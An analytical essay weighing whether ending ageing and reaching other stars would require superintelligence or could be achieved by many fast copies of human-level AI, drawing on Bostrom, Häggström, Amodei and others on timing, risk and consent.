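# Whether immortality and interstellar travel need superintelligence, or human-level AI is enough

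## What the question asks

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but several large companies are working towards one, and many people hope it will end death from ageing and make travel to other stars possible. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, counts both hopes among the visions that its developers often cite, but argues that AI tools could deliver such technologies without superintelligence. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. The factual question between these positions is whether a great many copies of an AI about as capable as a skilled human would reach the same two goals, and if so, how much later.

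### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the term has that meaning below. Narrow AI is designed for a limited task, such as predicting protein structures, and has no general competence or goals of its own. It is also called tool AI, although Aguirre's "Tool AI" is a wider class that includes very capable systems, as long as they do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

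Aguirre also thinks "human-level" is a poor label, because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, and AI is already ahead in some abilities. He prefers to define AGI as high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, at or above the level of top humans, which is a stricter test than matching a skilled professional. Definitions of superintelligence vary too. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (Batin, Turchin and colleagues, 2017) reserves the term for AI that overtakes the whole of human civilisation, while Bostrom doesn't define either human-level AI or superintelligence precisely, since his argument does not depend on where the line falls.

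*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists his three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of very many smaller minds working together, and it does best on problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any human, roughly as humans think better than other animals. Each kind suits different tasks, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. But each could in time build the other two, so their indirect reach is the same.

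The line between human-level AI and superintelligence is blurry. Suppose a laboratory has a program that works as well as a good biologist. The laboratory can make a million copies of it and run them faster on better chips. No copy is smarter than the biologist, but together they are close to being both a collective superintelligence and a speed superintelligence. Only quality superintelligence is clearly distinct from human-level AI.

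It is debatable how close many copies of a human-level AI would come to superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence* uses the definition in Bostrom's book, which requires the group to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. If today's scientific community counts as such a system, adding minds may not easily meet that standard. Ten people looking for one fact find it only a little sooner than one person does, whereas a person who thinks ten times faster finds it ten times sooner. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed, from a personal count based on four lists of major advances, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, because science cannot absorb most of what it produces. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments were done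 first, and doubted that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged. A personal count and an anecdote are weak evidence, but if the first commenter is right, a million artificial biologists might achieve far less than their number suggests.

Most precisely, the question is therefore whether ending ageing and reaching the stars would take ideas that no human could have, or an enormous amount of the kind of thinking humans already do. In the second case, many fast copies of a human-level AI are enough, whether or not the copies together are called a superintelligence.

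### Where AI stands in late 2026

Present systems don't fit any of these definitions well. On some tasks they are far ahead of nearly everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on a simulated company network that it expected no model of 2026 to break into, and a later version of Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Present systems do worse at everyday professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own agents succeed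 on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that AI already accounts for most of a near-doubling in the pace of improvement at Anthropic.

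METR also publishes the best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, rates each task by how long the people took, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, second-hand from The Information, that the new horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra is about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

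A larger caveat is that AI models are weaker at work that requires judgment. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's older tasks, and developers can train models intensively on work of that sort. The November update added tasks without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, by a margin that grows every month. OpenAI's figures support him on the level of ability, but those figures also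 doubled in seven months. Weak judgment matters for ageing and starflight because researchers must choose which directions to pursue, and confirming that a choice was right takes years, or in the study of human ageing can take decades.

### What immortality would mean

Technological immortality means that ageing no longer limits how long people can live. They could still die from accidents or violence.

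A person's mortality hazard is their chance of dying per year. Ageing raises it. According to Batin and colleagues, it doubles every seven years, so it grows 32-fold in 35 years. If medicine held the hazard constant at m, the share of people still alive after t years would be about e^(−mt), and life expectancy would be 1/m. Bostrom sets m to the hazard of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is 0.05–0.08% a year. At 0.07%, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. It would be 2,000 years at 0.05% and 1,250 at 0.08%.

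An average of 1,400 years is far short of immortality. About 93% of such people would survive the next century, half would die within a thousand years, and about 3% would reach five thousand. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people today at 40 years, which implies a constant 2.5% risk of death each year, about 36 times as high. He considers 1,400 years conservative because most deaths in the early twenties have external causes, and superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicides. But the figure leaves out any catastrophe that would kill everyone at once. The result would be the same 1,400 years if human-level AI, or human biologists alone, developed medicine that kept a body's risk of death where it stands at 20.

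Ended ageing means that therapies stop or repair the damage well enough to keep the hazard flat. Longevity escape velocity, which Batin and colleagues credit to the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. If a person has 20 years left and medicine adds half a year every year, the remainder shrinks by only half a year at a time, and the person lives roughly 40 more years. If medicine adds nine tenths of a year, the person lives 200 more, and above one full year the remainder grows. The therapies available at any given time can therefore be imperfect, as long as better ones keep arriving in time. Batin and colleagues hope that narrow AI can get people now alive onto that path, and that they will then survive until more advanced AI appears.

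People might also survive through whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, which means running a detailed software model of a particular brain. An emulation does not age, and with regular backups it would survive the loss of any one machine, so Bostrom expects emulations to live far longer than 1,400 years. Batin and colleagues place emulation in the era of superintelligence and think it could bring the probability of death close to zero. Unlike rejuvenation, it raises a philosophical disagreement about whether the emulation would be the original person or a copy who remembers being that person. Brain preservation, which keeps a brain's structure intact after legal death in the hope of later revival, would let people wait for either rejuvenation or emulation.

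So a person can think superintelligence necessary for uploading and unnecessary for escape velocity, without any inconsistency.

### Three goals in interstellar travel

The simplest interstellar mission is a small flyby probe, which crosses another planetary system without stopping and radios back what it records. A probe that stops and builds something from local material is much harder. A ship that carries people is harder still in a different way, since it has to keep them alive for the whole voyage. All three need some autonomy on board because even the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is more than four light-years away, so sending a question to Earth and getting an answer would take nearly nine years.

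Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, sort probes by what their AI has to do. The simplest type, the Explorer, carries out a science programme that people wrote in advance for a star system astronomers have already studied from afar. Hein and Baxter judged that then-existing techniques such as deep learning could run an Explorer, but that its performance would fall towards zero in surroundings unlike its training data. A flyby needs less capable AI than an Explorer, which enters orbit and releases smaller probes. The Philosopher forms and tests its own hypotheses about things nobody foresaw. The Founder uses local resources on a large scale, for example to build a habitat ready for human settlers.

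A self-replicating probe builds copies of itself from material at its destination, and the copies can travel on to other stars. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's universal constructor, a machine that builds other machines from instructions and can copy itself if the instructions describe it. Hein and Baxter think the most advanced self-replicating probes would need AI that is similar to human intelligence, or superior to it in broad categories of task.

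On a crewed ship, AI has a smaller role, mainly finding faults, making repairs and planning the crew's work. An intermediate proposal is to send frozen embryos or single cells and have AI grow and raise the children after arrival.

However, flying a spacecraft and designing it can require different levels of AI. A probe with modest onboard software might still depend on an engine that only superintelligence could have invented.

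### Four meanings of "necessary"

Someone who calls superintelligence necessary for either goal may mean any of these:

1. The goal is impossible without it, however long people and human-level AI keep working.
2. The goal is possible without it, but not within the lives of people now alive.
3. The goal would come much later without it.
4. The goal would come at greater risk without it.

The debate over ageing is mostly about whether people now alive would live to benefit, how many would die in the meantime, and how much risk is worth taking to save them. The debate over interstellar travel is mostly about whether it is possible and at what risk.

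Impossibility is the hardest of these claims to defend. If a law of nature rules something out, superintelligence cannot do it either. The claim has to be that a workable design exists and that no number of human-level minds could ever find it. Bostrom does not say this about ageing. He writes that superintelligence would "enormously accelerate" medicine, and he considers scenarios in which life expectancy rises without advanced AI. His account of indirect reach counts against the claim as well, because whatever lies beyond human-level minds at first may come within reach of the systems that they go on to build. (That would of course bring in superintelligence by the back door.)

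Delay matters more for immortality than for interstellar travel, because people die while they wait. Bostrom's figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or some 62 million a year, though ageing does not cause all of them. Batin and colleagues write that if AGI arrives within about two decades, most people now living could use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely. If it arrives only towards the end of the century, they expect most of these people to benefit only if a huge effort on intermediate treatments keeps them alive until then. Launching a starship a century late would not cause deaths, and someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years could wait for it.

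How much the deaths weigh against other things depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, so it treats a delay in ending ageing as a very large loss. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. There could be a vast number of them, so humanity's survival matters most. Bostrom notes that on this view even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

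People disagree about whether superintelligence raises or lowers that risk. The main danger it adds is a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Aguirre considers superhuman general AI inherently uncontrollable, but he thinks the risks of AI tools can be governed like those of other powerful technologies. Bostrom grants that the danger is unprecedented, but he argues that without superintelligence humanity stays exposed to war, engineered pathogens and dangers from other technologies, and he expects that background risk to grow. A slower path is safer only if it avoids more danger from AI than it adds from other sources.

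## The case for pursuing superintelligence

People who want superintelligence soon usually make some mix of four claims. The first is that delaying superintelligence means more deaths, because people are dying now. The second is that some scientific problems may be too hard for human-level minds, however many work on them. The third is that superintelligence could protect humanity from other catastrophes, and the fourth is that it could make life far better as well as longer.

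Heads of AI companies have made similar promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2024 of "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony" and discovering all of physics, in an essay that the philosopher de Villiers-Botha quotes in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter. The central idea of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, is to fit a century of scientific progress into a decade, as the mathematician Häggström recounts in *Full speed ahead!*. In a follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes mainly about the risks but still expects the necessary AI within a few years, perhaps by late 2026.

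Amodei calls that AI a "country of geniuses in a data center". Taken literally, the phrase means a very large number of minds at the top of the human range, which is closer to many copies of a human-level AI than to a mind beyond human understanding. His promise about medicine could therefore come true without quality superintelligence.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom makes the most developed argument for superintelligence, starting from the 170,000 people who die each day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die within a few decades if nobody builds it. Other critics have compared AI development to Russian roulette, but declining to build AI would not keep people healthy the way declining to play Russian roulette does, because everyone alive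 today would still age.

Bostrom instead compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small and slowly growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success means many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much they value later years, how much better they would feel, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. The more skilful surgeon represents AI safety research. Waiting makes the operation safer, but the patient may die in the meantime. Bostrom concludes that people now alive have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, even on very pessimistic assumptions about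 the risk.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a taxi ride as the analogy instead. The driver offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to open, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The main difference from Bostrom's patient is that the passenger loses only five minutes by refusing. Häggström grants that a powerful AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but says it also endangers eight billion people rather than the four in the car, and that nobody knows the odds.

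Bostrom has the stronger argument in this exchange, because so many people die each day we wait. But his comparison also has a weakness, because it includes only one treatment. If a drug slowed the heart disease, the patient might sensibly take it and wait for the better surgeon.

### Why "sooner" does not show "necessary"

The number of people who die each day is a reason to want a cure quickly, whether it comes from superintelligence, human-level AI, narrow AI or ordinary medicine.

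Bostrom chose not to define AGI and superintelligence separately. This does little harm to his own argument, which is about when to launch some very powerful and risky system. If human-level AI turned into superintelligence within months, it would hardly matter which of them found the cure. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to go on from human-level AI to superintelligence.

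Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-level AI would end ageing in 30 years, and that superintelligence would end it in ten but add a 20% risk of killing everyone. Compared with no advanced AI, the benefit of superintelligence is an increase in remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Compared with human-level AI, the benefit is only that ageing ends 20 years sooner. About 1.2 billion people would die in those 20 years at the present rate, while a 20% risk to eight billion people is an expected loss of 1.6 billion, so superintelligence would be the worse choice. If the added risk were 10%, the expected loss would be 0.8 billion and superintelligence would be the better choice. The same death rate can therefore support either choice, depending on what human-level AI could do alone.

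Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that effective anti-ageing therapies could push the best launch date for superintelligence back considerably, and that they might come from weaker AI, from specialised uses of AGI that don't require its full deployment, or from medicine without AI. Confidence that such therapies were coming could be enough to justify a delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as now die in less than ten years, because the full death rate would apply for only five years and a tenth of it for the other 45.

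In the online discussion under his paper, Bostrom says that AI might speed up longevity medicine even before full general superintelligence. He adds that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the interests of those now alive would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace". His case for hurrying to superintelligence therefore gets weaker the better human-level AI turns out to be at medicine.

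Bostrom doubts that medicine developed without superintelligence will be good enough soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He considers an early breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. He works out how such a breakthrough would affect the timing, but the choice depends on how likely it is, which he doesn't estimate. Clinical trials would also slow down a drug designed by a superintelligence, so they are a reason to favour superintelligence only if it would need fewer of them.

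### Problems too hard for human-level minds

A stronger argument is that human-level science would never end ageing. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs and over a trillion possible groups of three, and genes are only one part of what changes with age. A million biologists, human or artificial, might each understand a small piece of this. Perhaps nobody would ever see how the pieces work together, and treatments for one kind of damage would keep making another kind worse. On this view, ending ageing requires a quality superintelligence, a single mind that can understand the whole system.

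Superintelligence would be necessary if human-level AI couldn't understand the body well enough to make people immortal, but the body's complexity alone doesn't show this. Meteorologists forecast the weather with computer models that no person could work through by hand. Human-level AI could build and use a similar model of the body without holding every interaction in mind. Nor do doctors always need to fully understand a treatment to use it. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

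The argument depends on there being an idea that no human-level mind could form, or even recognise if a computer search found it. No human can give an example of such an idea, which makes the claim very hard to refute but also leaves little reason to believe it about ageing in particular. Starship engines raise the same problem, since the failure to think of a design so far is only weak evidence that human-level minds never will.

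De Villiers-Botha complains that enthusiasts rarely explain how greater intelligence would solve the problems they list. De Villiers-Botha also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale with superintelligence higher up. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit the way they live, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence overall would help any of them.

The argument then considers two kinds of superintelligence. One with every possible mental ability could perhaps solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build it, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited one is easier to imagine, but it might lack the abilities the problem requires. De Villiers-Botha concludes that the hoped-for benefits are too uncertain to justify substantial risks, especially the risk of letting AI's energy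 use worsen climate change now and expecting superintelligence to fix it later.

Part of this criticism is out of date, because the chapter relies on research up to 2024 about the failings of AI systems, and models have since become far better at mathematics. But their judgment still lags behind, so the chapter is still right that their abilities are uneven.

De Villiers-Botha also argues that problems such as poverty persist partly because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests, and intelligence may not be enough to persuade them. This applies better to climate change than to ageing, because a drug that reversed ageing would not require that sacrifice from the people who took it. An interstellar mission falls in between, because a society would have to pay for something that few of its members would live to see, unless they had stopped ageing.

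The chapter also argues that there is good reason, at least on the face of it, to develop human-like AGI and accept some of the risk, because AGI could do dangerous and tedious work. Its objection is to taking much larger risks to go beyond human-like AGI.

### Protection from other catastrophes

Bostrom thinks the dangers that threaten everyone at once will grow. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars, counter new biological weapons, and advise governments on the likely results of their largest decisions.

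Weaker AI may add to the danger. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control huge swarms of drones, destabilise politics, or raise the stakes between rival states until they go to war. Advocates of superintelligence can use this to argue against stopping at human level, since a world that stopped there might have the new weapons without the best defences against them.

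Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance that it led to extinction were below 2%, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save it. Aaronson calls this limit his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He also judges the present risk to be well into double digits, above Aaronson's limit, and wants developers to prove that the risk is lower before they release anything.

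Protection also requires more than an obedient AI. Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. For example, a system that could design a vaccine against any virus could presumably design viruses too. If Nielsen is right, whether superintelligence makes the world safer would depend on who could use it and whether defences reached people faster than weapons did, as well as on solving alignment.

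Commenters under Bostrom's paper dispute how bad things would be without superintelligence. One, habryka, thinks that a world without advanced AI would soon find much safer technologies that would help humanity govern itself better. Another suggests that civilisation would probably rebuild after a collapse, in which case the long-term future gives no reason to hurry. Bostrom points out that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would still be devastating for people alive today, even if humanity recovered later. All three are making judgments about a world that nobody has seen, and none of them quantifies these judgments.

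This claim matters much more for interstellar travel than the daily deaths do, because an interstellar programme can survive a long delay but not the end of civilisation. Anyone who mainly wants humanity to reach the stars should therefore prefer whichever path humanity is more likely to survive. One commenter favoured caution, reasoning that humanity already has a good chance of getting the whole universe and that rushing could destroy that chance.

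### Better lives and worse ones

Superintelligence might improve life as well as extend it. Bostrom imagines people with their youthful health and lost abilities restored, living in a far richer world among friends and family who can also expect to go on living. But once life after superintelligence is clearly better than life before, making it another thousand times better hardly changes his preferred launch date, because the main thing is to live long enough to see it.

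Bostrom argues that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch superintelligence without extremely long delays. This holds if life afterwards would be much better, if people care somewhat less about the distant future than the near one, and if safety research keeps making progress. So there would still be a case for superintelligence after a cure for ageing, although the most urgent reason for it, preventing deaths from ageing, would be gone.

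Some people doubt that so many extra years are worth much. One version of this doubt, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, holds that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and that further years add little. He thinks people who hold this view confuse age itself with the illness, loneliness and lost independence that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the life they have left, but much weaker evidence about whether they would risk everyone's lives for another thousand years.

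A more serious difficulty is that some outcomes are worse than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that it compares ordinary life, long life and extinction, but leaves out a world in which powerful people align AI to themselves and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that servitude would lose its economic purpose once machines did everything better. The first answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant over others, and that having machines do the work wouldn't give them that feeling.

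*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) presents superintelligence as a possible cause of such risks and a possible cure for them. In Bostrom's comparison to surgery, an outcome with such suffering would correspond to a patient who survives the operation but lives in constant pain. His calculations can't count that outcome as a loss, because they assign a positive value to every year lived after a successful launch. Including it would lower the level of risk worth accepting, though nobody knows by how much.

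### Consent, children and future people

Häggström accepts that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds an aligned superintelligence. His objections to Bostrom's argument are about who gets a say in the decision and whose interests count.

On the first point, Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and he calls the mindset behind the omission shockingly elitist. Bostrom's own comparison is to surgery, where a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. In his 2025 paper, Häggström considers how this rule could work for a whole society. If every person had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affected many people. If individuals had no veto, some would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this should no longer be called informed consent. Häggström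 therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understood it. He sees neither at present. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests requiring the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the discussion, writing that Bostrom lets a utilitarian planner decide on the operation and gives the patient's own wishes no role. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. He also expects the processes that actually settle the matter to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to work out which way different groups should want to push the decision.

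This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it does not entitle any company to act on the results. A vote would not remove the conflict between people's interests. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, who can more safely wait. A majority might well choose a delay that many in the minority would not survive.

Kulveit also pointed out that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They want happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but noted that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He thinks that AI could explain the world to people, and that most technology is already a mystery to its users. He conceded that the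 wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

That wish is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom's earlier work helped found the view that people in the far future matter enormously, so Häggström finds it striking that he now counts only people alive today. Bostrom describes the focus on people alive today as one perspective among several and doesn't claim it's correct. Häggström considers that a way to disown a reckless recommendation while still spreading it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also traces the special moral weight of extinction to Bostrom's earlier writing.

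The commenter habryka called it "deeply sociopathic" to base public decisions only on the interests of existing people. He argued that earlier generations who did so would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. He added that if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, though very little would have gone wrong on a strict person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments still come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, and that they often leave later generations with debt.

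Another commenter doubted that most people care very deeply about humanity's future. He cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The survey is compatible with the test case, because people can think extinction is terrible without thinking it incomparably worse than other disasters.

Even a moderate concern for humanity's survival changes the comparison with surgery. A heart patient who dies in an operation leaves children who live on, and humanity likewise survives deaths from ageing, but a failed launch of superintelligence could end it. One commenter illustrated this with two deals. In the first, the launch has some chance of killing everyone. In the second, a share of the population equal to that chance certainly dies, and the rest receive very long lives. The deals are equal in expected life-years.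 Most people would find the second monstrous, yet it at least leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that his simplest model leaves out many relevant considerations, and that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead.

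## The case that human-level AI is enough

A person who wants to save the people now dying can still oppose superintelligence, if weaker AI would save nearly as many. The argument that it would has five steps:

1. No known law of physics forbids ending ageing or reaching another star.
2. Human science would therefore probably manage both in time.
3. Human-level AI can do the same science.
4. Developers can make many copies of it and run them fast.
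5. Work that would take people centuries would therefore take years or decades.

The first step is fairly secure. A body takes in energy and can use it for repair, so the general tendency of things to wear out doesn't make ageing inevitable. Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that some turtles live for 200 years, so he sees no sign that humans are at a theoretical limit. Relativity allows travel between stars at any speed below that of light. The Voyager 1 probe travels at about 17 kilometres per second and would cover the distance to Alpha Centauri in about 75,000 years. That is far too slow to be useful, but no known law forbids a much faster ship.

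The second step is shakier, because physics allows many things that nobody will ever build. Death rates from some diseases are at least falling. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that human science is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a hundred years and by 95% in almost 150. Ageing has no such record of progress. Chinen, in *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, a 2026 blog post, complains that no longevity drug has done much better than rapamycin, which was discovered in a soil sample decades ago and would probably add less than ten years of healthy life. Spacecraft haven't been getting steadily faster either. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is still the fastest probe leaving the solar system.

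The third step is almost true by definition, except that biology also requires physical lab work. Amodei answers that AI would control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students. He means a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work, and says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI would only analyse data people had collected.

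The fourth step follows because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a model therefore already owns enough chips to run a great many copies.

Cancer is the usual illustration of the fifth step. Suppose people would cure it in 2200 without AI. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 and multiplied the research effort by a thousand, the cure might come around 2040, even with several years for trials and manufacturing. But progress may not increase in proportion to effort. Scientists designed the first covid vaccines very quickly, and most of the delay came from testing, making and distributing them. People who use the cancer example also tend to imagine hundreds of millions of digital researchers, each far more capable than any human. The case for stopping at human-level AI has to work without that extra ability.

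### What each stage of AI could add

Batin and colleagues consider what AI could do for life extension at three stages of its development. In the first stage, narrow AI would look for drugs that slow ageing, and for combinations of them. Most of these drugs extend a mouse's life by only 10–15%, and Batin and colleagues guess 5% for humans. Combinations might do better, but ten drugs can be combined in 1,024 ways and twenty in over a million, even if each drug is given at only one dose. A neural network could pick out the promising combinations, much as AlphaGo picks out promising moves in the board game Go. Narrow AI could also find biomarkers of ageing, which are measurements that predict how long a person has left to live. With good biomarkers, researchers could tell whether a treatment works before the people in the trial die.

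In the second stage, human-level AI would work as a scientist that forms hypotheses, organises experiments and publishes the results, and as a personal doctor that adjusts a patient's treatment every day. Household robots would collect data for clinical trials. Batin and colleagues then describe tiny machines or reprogrammed cells in the bloodstream that would first watch for disease, then help to treat it, then repair the body continuously and treat ageing, and finally replace human cells altogether. Batin and colleagues think only the last step probably needs superhuman AI.

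The third stage, superintelligence, would add machine bodies and uploading, and perhaps the reconstruction of dead people from the records they left behind.

On this account, human-level AI could be enough to treat ageing, and superintelligence would mainly protect people from other causes of death. Batin and colleagues say nobody has to wait for superintelligence, because a person only needs to live until longevity escape velocity. But they also write that practical immortality for most people becomes feasible once superintelligence arrives, which suggests they expect weaker AI to reach fewer people. They expect the human-level stage to be short, because an AI that can do most human work can also work on improving AI.

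All of this is speculation from 2017, and two of its authors worked for a foundation that promotes life extension. It shows that someone can describe a path to ending ageing that doesn't use superintelligence at any step, but not that the path would work.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's 2024 essay gives a well-known forecast of what a large population of AI scientists could do. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together.

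This is a higher standard than matching a skilled professional. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. But he then asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such minds, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", which is close to a description of superintelligence. His forecast supports the case for human-level AI only to the extent that somewhat weaker minds would produce similar results.

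To estimate those results, Amodei borrows an idea from economics and considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", or the benefit of adding more of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a research project may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists things that can hold a project back, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the limits of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many clever theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

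If experiments are the bottleneck in biology, a superintelligence would have little advantage over a good biologist. That helps the case for human-level AI, but the same bottleneck also hurts it, because a million good biologists would have little advantage over a thousand.

Amodei thinks intelligence matters a great deal in biology because of how the field progresses. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, and that together these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress. Examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of the CRISPR sequences in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn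 them into a general gene-editing tool. Many also began as side projects with little money. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so fit 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years.

The CRISPR story is good evidence that human-level AI is enough, because humans eventually had the missing idea. However, any list of past discoveries leaves out those that were too hard for people, so we can't use one to judge whether ending ageing depends on a discovery that hard. Researchers who make several major discoveries may also owe some of their success to money and good laboratories, which early success helps bring.

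Amodei predicts that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. He argues that this continues a trend, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. The trend is weak support, because most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, and he grants that slowing ageing would need different methods. People would also still age with a lifespan of 150. Amodei hopes the extra years would give them enough time to reach longevity escape velocity, but says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within the 5–10 years his forecast covers. He makes no forecast about starflight, and he names space exploration as one of the topics that make discussions of AI sound like science fiction.

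Amodei still believes most of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, but he now also wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The forecast also depends partly on regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he warned that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. At that rate, a medicine that AI discovered three years from now would reach patients 10 or 11 years from now. In 2024 he had guessed that a very effective drug could get through in about one year.

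### A million copies at ten times human speed

Suppose a company runs one million copies of a human-level AI, each working ten times as fast as a person. Together they would do ten million researcher-years of work every year. The world had nearly nine million human researchers in 2018, counted as full-time posts, and probably has 11 or 12 million now, so the copies would nearly double the world's research.

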